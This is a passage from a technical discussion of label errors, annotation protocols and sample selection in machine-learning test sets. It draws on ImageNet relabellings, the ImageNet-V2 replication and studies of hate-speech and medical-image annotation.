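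This comparison probably exaggerates the effect. An image could enter the group only if a network called ResNet-50 predicted a different label from the original and the workers accepted that prediction. That favours networks that behave like ResNet-50, and ResNet-18 is a smaller version of the same design. Northcutt and colleagues also leave open why larger networks would do worse. Larger networks may fit the annotators' habits more closely, or researchers may have chosen those networks' designs based on scores on these same labels.

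### ReImageNet

In August 2026, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues at the Czech Technical University in Prague published ReImageNet, a new set of labels for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*). It is much larger than an audit of a random sample, and it differs from a blind audit in ways that affect how to interpret its results.

Seven annotators labelled the images after training on deliberately difficult classes. The team sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes so that annotators didn't have to keep all 1,000 in mind. Before labelling a group, an annotator looked through its images and wrote a working definition of each class, because the official names often do not match the pictures. The class "tiger cat", for example, contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

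The annotators then drew a box around every object that belonged to an ImageNet class and stood out at first glance. They had first labelled every visible object, but the results depended on how hard each annotator searched, so the team changed the rule. The researchers occasionally gave the same images to several annotators without telling them and compared the results. The team kept revising the rules as new problem cases came up, so the annotators are now going through the images again under the final version. The team expects only minor changes.

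The annotators saw boxes proposed by one model and the 20 most likely classes according to another. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these suggestions may have influenced the labels. Suggestions can also help annotators catch real omissions. In an earlier study of part of the dataset, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), annotators rechecked images where their labels disagreed with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. In about half of these cases, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. The study can't show how many of these changes were corrections and how many came from annotators deferring to a plausible suggestion.

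About 12% of the original labels are wrong according to the new ones. In 4,150 images the annotators found ImageNet classes but not the one in the original label, and in another 1,886 they found no ImageNet class. A third of the images are multi-label, meaning that more than one class is correct.

The 12% includes labels that changed because the team revised some class definitions, as well as label errors. Guo compared ReImageNet with ReaL, an earlier relabelling in which people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. After setting aside images with an unsure annotation, Guo found 11.1% of the original labels wrong by ReImageNet and 15.7% wrong by ReaL. For 86% of images, the two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right, and only about 6% of the labels are wrong according to both.

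### Which models gain from the corrected labels

Correcting the labels helped some kinds of model much more than others. The table gives accuracies in percent for seven of the ten models Volkov and colleagues tested, and excludes images that show no ImageNet class. An answer counts as correct on the new labels if it names any class the annotators found. The last column covers the 2,763 images that show exactly one ImageNet class, and it differs from the recorded one.

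| Model | Kind | Original labels | New labels | Change | Right answers on wrongly labelled one-class images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 91.3 | 91.4 | +0.05 | 35.6 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 89.8 | 90.5 | +0.7 | 36.3 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 87.1 | 88.2 | +1.2 | 36.7 |
| SigLIP2-g | Trained on images with captions | 86.7 | 89.0 | +2.3 | 42.6 |
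| SigLIP | Trained on images with captions | 84.9 | 87.9 | +3.0 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Language model that accepts images | 72.5 | 77.6 | +5.1 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | Language model that accepts images | 71.0 | 77.0 | +6.1 | 45.7 |

EVA-02 has the highest accuracy overall but the lowest on the wrongly labelled images. This fits the explanation that classifiers learn their annotators' errors. Kertész's automatic clean-up raised EfficientNet-L2's score by 2.5 points, whereas new labels from people raised it by 0.7 points.

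The earlier study by Kisel and colleagues covers 625 of the classes and reports enough detail to fill in the correction formula:

- EVA-02: 90.1 − 5.8 + 5.7 = 90.0
- GPT-4o: 76.4 − 3.6 + 9.6 = 82.4

EVA-02's score barely changed, although more than a tenth of its answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On images where the annotators found other ImageNet classes but not the recorded one, EVA-02 gave the recorded label about 61% of the time and GPT-4o about 38%.

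The added term here is larger than a count of label errors would give, because it includes images where the recorded label is correct but the model named a second object that is also present. Kisel and colleagues also counted every answer as correct on images that show no ImageNet class. So some of GPT-4o's six-point gain comes from a more generous scoring rule, not from corrected labels.

### Estimating errors in sets derived from ImageNet

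Volkov and colleagues estimated how many labels are wrong in six of the many newer test sets that use ImageNet's classes with other pictures, without relabelling any of them. They used two models whose mistakes they regard as uncorrelated, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, and kept only the images on which both gave the same answer. On ImageNet, this shared answer was wrong 4.7% of the time, judged by the new labels. On ImageNet-V2, the replication set by Recht and colleagues, it differed from the recorded label on 11.2% of 6,801 images. They attribute the excess over 4.7% to label errors in ImageNet-V2, which gives an estimate of 436 wrong labels among its 10,000 images.

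The same calculation gives 433 wrong labels among the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older network misclassified. Across the six sets, the shared answer was wrong 1.7 to 5.8 times as often as on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues conclude that the derived sets "inherit and amplify" ImageNet's labelling errors, and they treat their counts as lower bounds.

The calculation scores the models' shared answers differently on the two test sets. On ImageNet, a shared answer is correct if it names any object that the annotators found, but on ImageNet-V2 it has to match the single recorded label. If both models predict "keyboard" for a picture of a mouse and a keyboard, and the recorded label is "mouse", the answer counts as correct on ImageNet and as evidence of a label error on ImageNet-V2. Because a third of ImageNet's images show several classes, this difference could produce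 much of the excess. A fairer version would score the shared answers against the original single labels on both test sets.

The estimate also assumes that the two models are jointly wrong equally often on both sets. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, because its images were selected to be hard for a classifier, and two models may well make the same mistake on a hard image. Both problems push the estimate up, so it may not be a lower bound. The estimate also omits every wrong label on images where the two models disagree and every wrong label that both reproduce, which pushes it down.

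An independent team has relabelled all of ImageNet-V2 using human annotators, and Guo reports that 11.9% of the recorded labels are wrong according to the new ones. That is about 1,190 labels, so the estimate of 436 was indeed a lower bound, and well below that count. The relabelling used much the same procedure as ReaL, which found 15.7% of ImageNet's own labels wrong. The replication set therefore appears to have no more label errors than the original, which counts against the claim of amplification. Label errors could still contribute to the drop in accuracy between the two sets if classifiers reproduce more of the wrong labels in one than in the other.

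### Why hard test sets collect label errors

When classifiers score close to 100% on a test set, researchers often build a harder one by keeping only examples that current models get wrong. A correct prediction counts as wrong when the label is wrong, so this filter keeps mislabelled examples along with difficult ones.

Take a pool of 10,000 images in which 5% of the labels are wrong. Suppose a model fails on 90% of the mislabelled images and on 15% of the rest. It fails on 450 of the 500 mislabelled images and on 1,425 of the 9,500 others. A test set made of its failures has 1,875 images, and 24% of them have a wrong label. In general, the share of wrong labels among the failures is

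$$\theta = \frac{\pi s}{f},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the pool, $s$ is the share of mislabelled images on which the model fails, and $f$ is the share of all images on which it fails. Improving the model makes $f$ smaller, while $s$ stays high as long as the model does not reproduce the errors. Adding more models has a similar effect. If a second model also has to fail, and it fails on 90% of the remaining mislabelled images and 40% of the remaining correct ones, the share of wrong labels rises to 42%.

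Guo measured this effect in November 2026 on the ImageNet validation images, using ReImageNet to decide which labels are wrong. A single ResNet-50 gets about a quarter of the images wrong, and 28% of those have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Keeping only the images that all 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels get wrong leaves 1,892, and 61% of those with a clear annotation are mislabelled. Another 26% have a correct label but show several classes. Only 11% are correctly labelled images of a single class, which is what the maker of a hard test set is looking for. Each time the filter halves the number of remaining images, the share of wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.4.

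This pattern also held for classifiers that Guo had not used to find it, with an average error of 2.4 points. It underestimated the effect on new images. Human relabelling found that 67% of the ImageNet-V2 images that all 66 classifiers get wrong are mislabelled, compared with a predicted 46%.

### ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A

Published hard sets have this problem to different degrees because their makers handled the filtered images differently. ImageNet-Hard has 10,980 images that CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, misclassified in all 324 zoomed and shifted crops. Its makers removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. About half of the images come from ImageNet, and Guo looked most of those up in ReImageNet. For 32% of the images looked up, none of the answers ImageNet-Hard accepts is correct.

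For images from the other sources, such as sketches, Guo relied on the single annotator who had missed 4 of 14 wrong labels in the control images. This person found 41% of the labels wrong, or an estimated 57% after correcting for missed errors. The estimate is rough because the annotator could not decide on 57 of the 200 images, and some of the "wrong" labels may belong to objects that nobody can recognise from the photograph.

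The same annotator found a much lower error rate in ImageNet-A, judging 10% of its labels wrong. The 95% interval is 5 to 16%, so this rate is not measurably higher than ImageNet's 11.1%. However, the annotator was unsure about 60 of the 200 images, and the rate could be anywhere from 7 to 37% depending on how many of those labels are counted as wrong. The two language models jointly rejected only one of the 14 labels that the annotator found wrong.

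One likely reason for the difference is that people picked clear images of single objects for ImageNet-A after the network had filtered the images. Guo found something similar in AdVQA, a benchmark of questions about images. Its makers kept questions that fooled models, then had people check that each question was valid. Its annotators disagreed about the answers less often than those of an ordinary benchmark of the same type. ImageNet-A's filter also let its network choose among only 200 classes. When Guo applied that rule to ImageNet's own images, 24% of the remaining images were mislabelled, whereas the general pattern predicted 60%.

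Correcting the labels may not change accuracy much, even when a third of them are wrong. Guo rescored the best of 103 classifiers on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, using only images that show at least one ImageNet class and counting a prediction as correct only if the ReImageNet annotators had found that class in the image. Accuracy went from 64.3% to 65.3%, and the interval for the change includes zero. The classifier lost 13% of its original successes and recovered 26% of its original errors, which is about 64.3 − 8.4 + 9.3 in the correction formula. The ranking of the classifiers changed little.

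Guo also tried a more lenient method that accepted both the correct classes and the original wrong labels. The same classifier's score then rose from 62.5% to 70.5% on a slightly larger set of images. Like an audit of only the classifier's mistakes, lenient scoring leaves out the subtracted term.

Wrong labels do not fully explain why hard sets are difficult. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers get wrong, and kept the 444 that show only the recorded class according to both ReImageNet and ReaL. Another 36 classifiers that were not used to choose the images averaged 22% accuracy on the 5,735 images and 44% on the 444, compared with 79% on the full validation set.

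## Comparing the rules by which the two sets were labelled

With the label errors corrected, the comment filter scores 93.0% on the standard test set and 80.0% on the new comments. The auditors judged each set by its own definition of abuse, so the remaining 13.0-point gap includes any effect of differences between the definitions.

Suppose the original team counted a comment as abusive only if it attacked a person, while the new team also counted attacks on groups. "All cyclists are parasites" is then harmless under the old rules and abusive under the new ones, and both labels are correct. A filter trained on the old labels lets the comment through, which counts as a mistake on the new set.

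Such a label follows its annotator's instructions, unlike a label error. It conflicts only with the other team's rules, so the company has to decide which rules it wants. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) draw the distinction more generally. Labels that vary with how annotators were asked are noisy if every example has one true label, but if the different labels are equally valid, the researchers have caused a concept shift themselves.

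A change in labelling rules can reduce a system's score to zero. Wang (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, trained a detector that draws boxes around signs of disease in photographs. For mosaic virus, the annotators had mostly drawn boxes around whole leaves. Wang made a second version of the labels by shrinking each mosaic virus box to the central quarter of its area. The virus mottles the whole leaf, so the smaller boxes still contain diseased tissue and are not wrong.

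A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the recorded box by at least 0.5, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a box is centred inside a larger one and has a quarter of its area, the two overlap by 0.25. On the same images, the detector's average precision for mosaic virus was 0.76 against the original boxes and 0 against the smaller ones. A detector trained on the smaller boxes scored 0.46 against them, so disease signs at that scale were detectable.

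### What to compare

The comparison should cover the whole annotation protocol, including the class definitions, the number of answers allowed per example and the rule for combining votes. Published descriptions often leave some of this out. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites research from 2020 in which a third of the datasets examined had no annotation guidelines. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that more than half gave no information about who the annotators were. The company may therefore have to ask the original team for the missing details.

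Definitions can differ in whether classes may overlap. In the Davidson tweet dataset, hate speech and offensive language were originally mutually exclusive. Kern and colleagues found this rule too restrictive, so when they relabelled 3,000 of the tweets, they let annotators choose both.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two aims that annotation instructions can have. Descriptive annotation asks people what they think, which suits a study of opinions. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply a written standard, which suits a platform enforcing its own policy. The team randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets from Davidson. They measured agreement as the average percentage of matching labels and as kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often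 as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators agreed no more when given the short definition than when asked for their personal opinions. Two test sets that share a one-paragraph definition of abuse may therefore have quite different labels, because annotators fall back on their own views.

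Labels can depend on who the annotators are. Röttger and colleagues cite studies in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely to rate random comments as toxic. Background can matter for pictures too. Volkov and colleagues note that all the annotators of ReImageNet were European, and that some ImageNet classes, such as the abaya, were outside their experience.

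The rule for combining votes can change a label even if every vote stays the same. If 40% of all annotators would call a comment abusive and three of them are asked, there is a 35% chance that the majority will call it abusive, a 78% chance that at least one will and a 6% chance that all three will. Among the hate-speech datasets in *Web(er) of Hate*, disagreements were settled by simple majority in 48, by additional annotators in 27 and in meetings in eight.

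Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments, records the share of raters who found each comment toxic. In one example from *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026), 59% of raters found an insult to someone's intelligence toxic. In another, 40% found a comment that called women a sub-species toxic. A commercial moderation model gave both comments a 0.96 probability of being toxic. Under a majority rule, only the first counts as toxic, so the model is wrong about the second. If a third of the raters were enough, it would be right about both. A team that has kept the individual votes can test the effect of such a rule without collecting new labels.

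### Labelling one sample under both sets of rules

To measure the combined effect of these differences, the company can label the same comments under both sets of rules. The sample should be random and the labelling blind, as in the audit for label errors. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes relabelling texts for attributes of the speaker, such as being a child or eating meat, under refined guidelines. Agreement between the old and new labels, measured by kappa, was high for some attributes and low for others. But the relabelled texts came from a subset chosen for disagreement, so the kappas probably understate agreement on the whole dataset.

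An annotator who has learned one definition may keep applying it when using the other, so it is safer to assign each annotator at random to one set of rules, as Kern and Röttger did in their experiments. The team should combine the votes as each protocol requires.

Suppose the company has the 1,000 new comments labelled under the old rules. The result differs from the corrected new labels for 80 comments. Under the old rules, 60 of the filter's mistakes become correct and 20 of its correct answers become mistakes:

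$$80.0 + 6.0 - 2.0 = 84.0.$$

The difference in labelling rules therefore accounts for 4.0 ± 1.7 points of the 13.0-point gap to the standard test set, leaving 9.0 ± 2.6 points.

Careless relabelling is unlikely to produce this gain. If annotators had changed 80 labels at random, about 64 of the changes would have been to comments that the filter had classified correctly, and its score would have fallen to about 75.2%. Two groups using the same rules will still disagree about some comments, so a second group should also label the comments by the old rules. Its disagreements with the first group will show how many of the 80 changes are ordinary variation between people.

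The company could also label a sample of the standard test set under the new rules. The change of rules may have a different effect there, because attacks on groups may be rarer among the old comments. If the filter scored 91.0% on that sample, the new rules would lower its score by two points on the old comments and four on the new ones. The gap between the two sets would be 11.0 points under the new rules and 9.0 under the old. The 84.0% score measures how well the filter does its original job on new comments. If the company wants to enforce the new definition, it should use the 80.0% score and consider relabelling the training comments.

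### When the same definitions give different labels

Labels can also change when the definitions stay the same. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of an interface, with identical definitions of hate speech and offensive language. One version asked about both on one screen, and the others split the questions over two screens or two rounds. Each tweet got three annotations per version. The share of hate-speech annotations ranged from 26.8% on the single screen to 33.5% when annotators judged all their tweets for hate speech before judging them for offensive language. The share of offensive-language annotations ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%.

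The team then trained BERT classifiers on the labels from each version and tested them on the labels from all five. The classifiers did not do best on test labels from their own version, as they should have if a mismatch between protocols caused the drop in score. Some versions had test labels that were easier or harder to predict whichever labels the classifier had learned from. On the pooled test set, the choice of training version changed balanced accuracy by about three points for offensive language and two for hate speech. An interface can therefore change the score on a diagnostic set even when retraining on matching labels does not help. This result concerns changes in layout, and a change of definition might have a different effect.

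Kern and colleagues left open whether language models are also sensitive to how the task is set up. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* by having seven models label the same 3,000 tweets. They varied whether a prompt asked about hate speech and offensive language together, whether it contained one tweet or six, and whether it asked for a confidence score. They kept the definitions the same and had each model label every tweet three times under each of the 12 designs.

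The median kappa was 0.91 when a model repeated the task with the same design, 0.76 between designs, and 0.54 between the models and the majority of human annotators. Depending on the model and design, the models labelled between 14.5% and 53.0% of the tweets as hate speech. Putting six tweets in one prompt lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 points on average. An ordinary 95% interval for that share, which accounts only for the choice of tweets, extends 1.5 points either way. Including the choice of model and design widened it to 12.8 points.

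The share of tweets in each class had a standard deviation of 5.6 to 5.7 points across the designs for language models, compared with 2.7 to 3.3 points across Kern's five versions for people. The comparison is rough because the two experiments varied different things. But if people labelled the old comments and a language model labelled the new ones, the company should treat that as a change of protocol, even if the model gives almost identical labels when run again.

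### Images with more than one right answer

ImageNet's annotators saw a class description and a grid of pictures, and selected the pictures that contained an object of that class. They had instructions to ignore other objects, so a picture of a keyboard and a mouse can have "mouse" as its only correct label.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, asked annotators to label every distinct object in 10,000 of the images, choosing from a shortlist of classes. They found objects from several classes in 2,156 images. For 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object that did not match the recorded label. Classifiers scored roughly 10 points lower on the images with several objects, and this loss almost disappeared when naming any object in the image counted as correct.

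If a larger share of images in a replication set than in the original have more than one valid label, classifiers will score lower on it without being worse at recognising objects. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues argue in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024, revised 2025) that this explains much of the drop on ImageNet-V2. According to their labels, about 16% of the images in ImageNet have more than one valid label, compared with 48% in ImageNet-V2. Across the 315 classifiers they tested, top-1 accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet. When they accepted any valid label, the drop narrowed to between 0 and 11 points, and 78 classifiers lost less than one point.

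However, those two shares come from different relabelling efforts. For ImageNet, the team used ReaL, which offered annotators up to eight classes per image. For ImageNet-V2, they used the labels from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024), in which two annotators chose among 20 classes that EVA-02 suggested for each image. Five more experienced annotators then reviewed 6,425 of the 10,000 images. Annotators who see more suggestions will probably accept more labels, regardless of what the images show.

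The same paper describes earlier work by Shankar and colleagues, who labelled 1,000 images from each set by hand. They found that 30.0% of the ImageNet images and 34.4% of the ImageNet-V2 images had multiple valid labels. The difference is 4.4 ± 4.1 percentage points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance.

| Relabelling | Test set | Method | Multi-label images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReaL | ImageNet | Judge up to 8 proposed classes | 16% |
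| Tsipras and colleagues | ImageNet, 10,000 images | One label per distinct object | 22% |
| Shankar and colleagues | ImageNet, 1,000 images | Manual labelling | 30.0% |
| Volkov and colleagues | ImageNet | Box the objects that stand out at first glance | 33.3% |
| Shankar and colleagues | ImageNet-V2, 1,000 images | Manual labelling | 34.4% |
| Anzaku, Hong and colleagues | ImageNet-V2 | Choose among 20 proposed classes, then review | 48% |

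Estimates of the share of images with several labels differ by 17 points for ImageNet alone. Kisel and colleagues even found several labels in about 40% of the images in 625 selected classes. The share evidently depends heavily on how the annotators work, so the jump from 16% to 48% does not measure how much the pictures themselves differ.

Suppose a classifier scores $p$ points lower on multi-label images than on others, and that $p$ is the same in both test sets. If the share of such images rises from $m$ to $m'$, its accuracy falls by $p\,(m' - m)$. With the 10 points that Tsipras and colleagues measured, this rough estimate implies that a rise from 16% to 48% lowers accuracy by 3.2 points, and a rise from 30.0% to 34.4% lowers it by 0.4. Either way, the change in share does not account for most of the usual drop of 11 to 14 points.

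Accepting any valid label narrowed the drop by more than this for many classifiers, probably because the new labels accept more classes per image. Going by the counts that Anzaku and colleagues publish, the average is about 1.2 classes per image for ImageNet and at least 1.9 for ImageNet-V2. A classifier therefore has more ways to be right on the new set, so the narrowing probably overstates the effect of multi-label images. A fair test would need the same people to label a mixture of images from both sets, with the same number of suggestions and without knowing where each image came from.

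Anzaku and colleagues also report that the drop shrinks to between 0 and 6 points on a stricter metric, average subgroup multi-label accuracy (ASMA). If an image has $g$ valid labels, the metric takes the classifier's top $g$ guesses and compares them with those labels. The printed formula checks all 1,000 classes and averages the matches. If $h$ of the guesses are right, the classifier has missed $g-h$ labels and named $g-h$ wrong ones, so the image scores

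$$1 - \frac{2(g-h)}{1000}.$$

Under the printed formula, a classifier that gets all nine guesses wrong on an image with nine labels would still score 98.2%. But the paper reports 67 to 75% for its ten best classifiers on artificial images with two to nine objects, so the formula cannot have produced these results. The share of an image's labels that the classifier finds, $h/g$, would give values in this range, but the paper does not define the metric that way. Until someone checks the code, the range of 0 to 6 points is hard to interpret.

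ASMA also gives equal weight to each group of images with the same number of labels, so the 161 ImageNet images with five labels count as much as the 39,394 with one. Anzaku and colleagues conclude that classifiers perform "equally well or even better" on ImageNet-V2, but this contradicts their own results, in which some classifiers still lose 11 points when any valid label is accepted as correct. They also acknowledge that a difference remains even between images with the same number of labels.

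### Medical images

Hospitals can have good reasons to label the same condition differently. *Rethinking Generalization* (Nichyporuk, Cardinell et al., 2022) gives the example of two hospitals that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. One wants to count the lesions and draws many small outlines, while the other wants to measure their volume and draws fewer, larger ones. A model trained at either hospital would score lower at the other, even if the scans were identical.

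In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on four large collections of chest X-rays and tested them on other collections. The classifiers still detected some findings well, such as an enlarged heart, but not others, such as "infiltration". The team argues that a change in the images alone would not produce such uneven results, so the labels must mean different things in different collections. The results suggest this but don't prove it, because a change of scanner could also affect faint findings more than obvious ones. The team's more direct evidence comes from X-rays that other groups had relabelled, where agreement with the original labels for pneumonia was as low as 10%, measured by F1.

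Annotations can also determine the classifier's input. In *Mitigating annotation shift in cancer classification using single image generative models*, Buetas Arcas, Osuala and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on mammogram patches cut with a tight box around each lesion. Its accuracy was 92.9% on tightly cut patches and 78.0% on patches of the same lesions cut three times as wide and high. A classifier trained and tested on the loose patches scored 88.7%, so about 4 points of the 15-point drop may reflect that looser patches are harder to classify. The rest comes from the mismatch between training and test patches.

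### When disagreement caps the score

When annotators disagree about an example, its recorded label depends partly on who happened to label it. No classifier can predict that from the example alone. Let $p_i(y)$ be the share of the annotator population that would give label $y$ to example $i$. If the recorded label is the answer of one annotator drawn at random, the best a classifier can do is to give the most popular answer. Its expected accuracy on $M$ examples is therefore at most

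$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max_y p_i(y).$$

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, expresses the same limit as a minimum error rate and stresses that it depends on how the test set turns votes into labels. If 70% of annotators would call a comment abusive, a classifier that calls it abusive matches one random annotator 70% of the time, the majority of three annotators 78%, and the majority of nine 90%. With enough votes, the minimum error rate falls almost to zero for any comment that does not split annotators evenly.

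A classifier can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, although people often treat the annotators' agreement rate as a cap. Two random annotators agree about this comment only 58% of the time, but a classifier that always gives the more popular answer agrees with a random annotator more often than that.

If the new set contains a larger share of contested comments than the old one, even a perfect filter will score lower on it. Suppose annotators split 70 to 30 on every contested comment and agree completely on the rest, and each label is the majority of three votes. If 5% of the old comments and 30% of the new ones are contested, the highest expected scores are 98.9% and 93.5%, a drop of 5.4 points. The company should not subtract this from the remaining 9.0 points, because the auditors and the annotators who applied the old rules have already replaced some of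 the labels that such votes decided.

The cap is hard to estimate from a few votes per example. Three annotators will all agree on about 37% of comments that are really split 70 to 30, so counting votes makes the examples look clearer than they are. Inoshita examined GoEmotions, a collection of comments each labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 people. With seven classes of emotion, the estimated minimum error ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%, depending on the statistical method. Estimates of the share of a typical classifier's error that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. The only claim that held up under all of Inoshita's checks is that at least about a third of the classifier's error is unavoidable.

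Such a cap depends on the annotators and their instructions. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed guidelines raised agreement about the same tweets from 74% to 94%, which also raises the highest score a classifier could reach. The company can therefore raise the cap by writing clearer rules if it wants the filter to enforce a policy. To learn what readers find abusive, it can keep the votes and compare the filter's probabilities with the share of people who objected. Yadav did this with the commercial moderation model on Civil Comments. When the model gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, on average only 49% of raters had called it toxic.

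## Which examples the annotators let into the test set

With the label errors corrected and the old rules applied, the comment filter still scores 9.0 points lower on the new comments than on the standard test set. Part of this gap may come from which comments the annotators chose to include. Even with correct labels and identical rules, two test sets can differ in difficulty if one team kept the borderline comments and the other threw them out. The ImageNet replication by Recht and colleagues shows how much this choice can affect scores.

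### How the team rebuilt the ImageNet test set

The team wanted to replicate ImageNet's validation images, almost all of which came from the photo site Flickr, so they searched Flickr for each class using the synonyms that define it in WordNet, a dictionary database. They sorted results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" order might rely on a model trained on ImageNet and so favour pictures that such models recognise.

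The team gathered 208,145 candidate photographs from the year after July 2012, when ImageNet released its last public data, adding a second year for classes with too few pictures. They avoided ImageNet's own collection years because ImageNet might already have used the best pictures from them, and near-duplicates would have been hard to spot.

Many of the candidates did not show the right object, so the team hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker did the original ImageNet task, picking out the photographs of one class from a grid of 48 images. At least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who accept its proposed label.

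Each grid also contained at least three validation images of the same class, placed at random, so the team had selection frequencies for old and new images from the same workers. The team needed these because the ImageNet papers do not report how much agreement each class required, and it could not rehire the original workers from 2010 to 2012.

For each class, the team sorted the old images into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 40% of a class's old images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of its ten new images came from that bin. The researchers then reviewed every image themselves and replaced wrong ones and near-duplicates until nothing changed, which took 33 rounds. In one round, about half the great white shark images showed museum models or statues. The review raised the accuracy of the network they used to check it by about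 4 points, so it did not cause the drop. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was finished.

The new images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, against 0.71 for the old ones. They looked slightly easier, if anything, yet the networks scored 11 to 14 points lower on them.

### Three test sets from one pool

The team also built two other test sets from the same candidates, changing only the rule for choosing among them. For one, they drew ten images per class from those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. For the other, they took the ten images per class with the highest selection frequencies. The table shows how the classifiers' average accuracy changed relative to the original validation set.

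| Sampling rule | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the old images' frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| Ten highest per class | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

All three sets came from Flickr and went through the same annotation task and manual review, but top-1 accuracy differs by about 14 points between the first and the last. The gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks the team tested is about the same size, excluding the 2012 network AlexNet and small networks tuned to match it. So a replication of ImageNet could have reported a large drop, a small drop or a gain, depending on a rule that few readers would have thought to question. Recht and colleagues calculate that they could have made an even harder set in which, on average, more than half of the workers still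 selected each image.

They describe the images in all three sets as correctly labelled, based on their own review. But human relabelling reported by Guo contradicted many labels in the frequency-matched set, and Kertész's automatic clean-up changed 292 of that set's labels and removed 524 of its images. Workers reject an image if it is hard to recognise or if it shows something else, so some of the accuracy gained by requiring a higher selection frequency may come from fewer wrong labels.

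Selection frequency also does not explain why an image is hard. Recht and colleagues suggest object size, photo filters or unusual poses, but did not test these. In their CIFAR-10 replication, they trained networks to tell old test images from new ones, and the best got 53.1% right, barely better than guessing. With only 3,200 training images, the networks may have missed a subtle difference, but an obvious change of style is unlikely.

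For ImageNet, *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) compared the two sets and found that the new one has more people posing for a picture in its "dining table" class. Its "horizontal bar" class also includes the men's final from the 2012 Olympics, held after ImageNet's collection had ended. The paper conjectures that the passage of time explains some of the drop. That would not explain why accuracy rose above its original level on the ten most-selected images, which are just as recent.

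Accuracy has also fallen on a replication made with different annotators. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes CIFAR-10.2, a second replication of CIFAR-10 from the same parent collection, and attributes the difference between the two datasets to filtering by human annotators. *Deephys* (2023) reports accuracy about 10 points lower on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10, and finds many mislabelled and difficult images in CIFAR-10.2.

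### Matching on a noisy measurement

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the matching used to build the frequency-matched set had introduced a bias. That set had seemed to rule out selection as the cause of the 11.8-point drop, since workers had selected its images as often as the old ones.

They explain it with two piles of coins. The coins in pile A are rigged to land heads every time, and the coins in pile B are fair. To pick coins from pile B that behave like those in pile A, somebody flips every coin ten times and keeps the ones from pile B that land heads all ten times. About one fair coin in a thousand will do so. These coins match the rigged ones on the recorded flips, but they are still fair, and it would take more flips to show the difference.

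Ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, $q$, which is the share of all possible workers who would select it. ImageNet's images had already been filtered for agreement, while the Flickr pool contained many poor ones. A Flickr image with eight votes out of ten is therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with eight votes to be a poorer image that got them by chance. Matching the two by vote count lets images into the new set that are harder than we would expect from their votes.

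Engstrom and colleagues calculate the size of the effect in a simplified model, where the true selection frequencies $q$ follow beta distributions, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The frequencies follow $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ in the pool and $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)$, which has more weight near 1, in the original test set. The ratio of the second curve to the first is proportional to $q$, so a perfect filter would accept each candidate with a probability proportional to $q$.

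The replicators see only $h$ votes out of $n$. Matching on the votes means accepting a candidate in proportion to how much more common $h$ votes are among the original images than in the pool, and in this model that ratio is proportional to $h+\alpha$. Since $h$ averages $nq$, an image with true frequency $q$ gets in with a probability proportional to $nq+\alpha$. The $nq$ part does the intended filtering. The $\alpha$ part is the same for every candidate, however few people would select it, so it adds a sample of the pool that nobody has filtered. The true frequencies in the new set therefore follow the mixture

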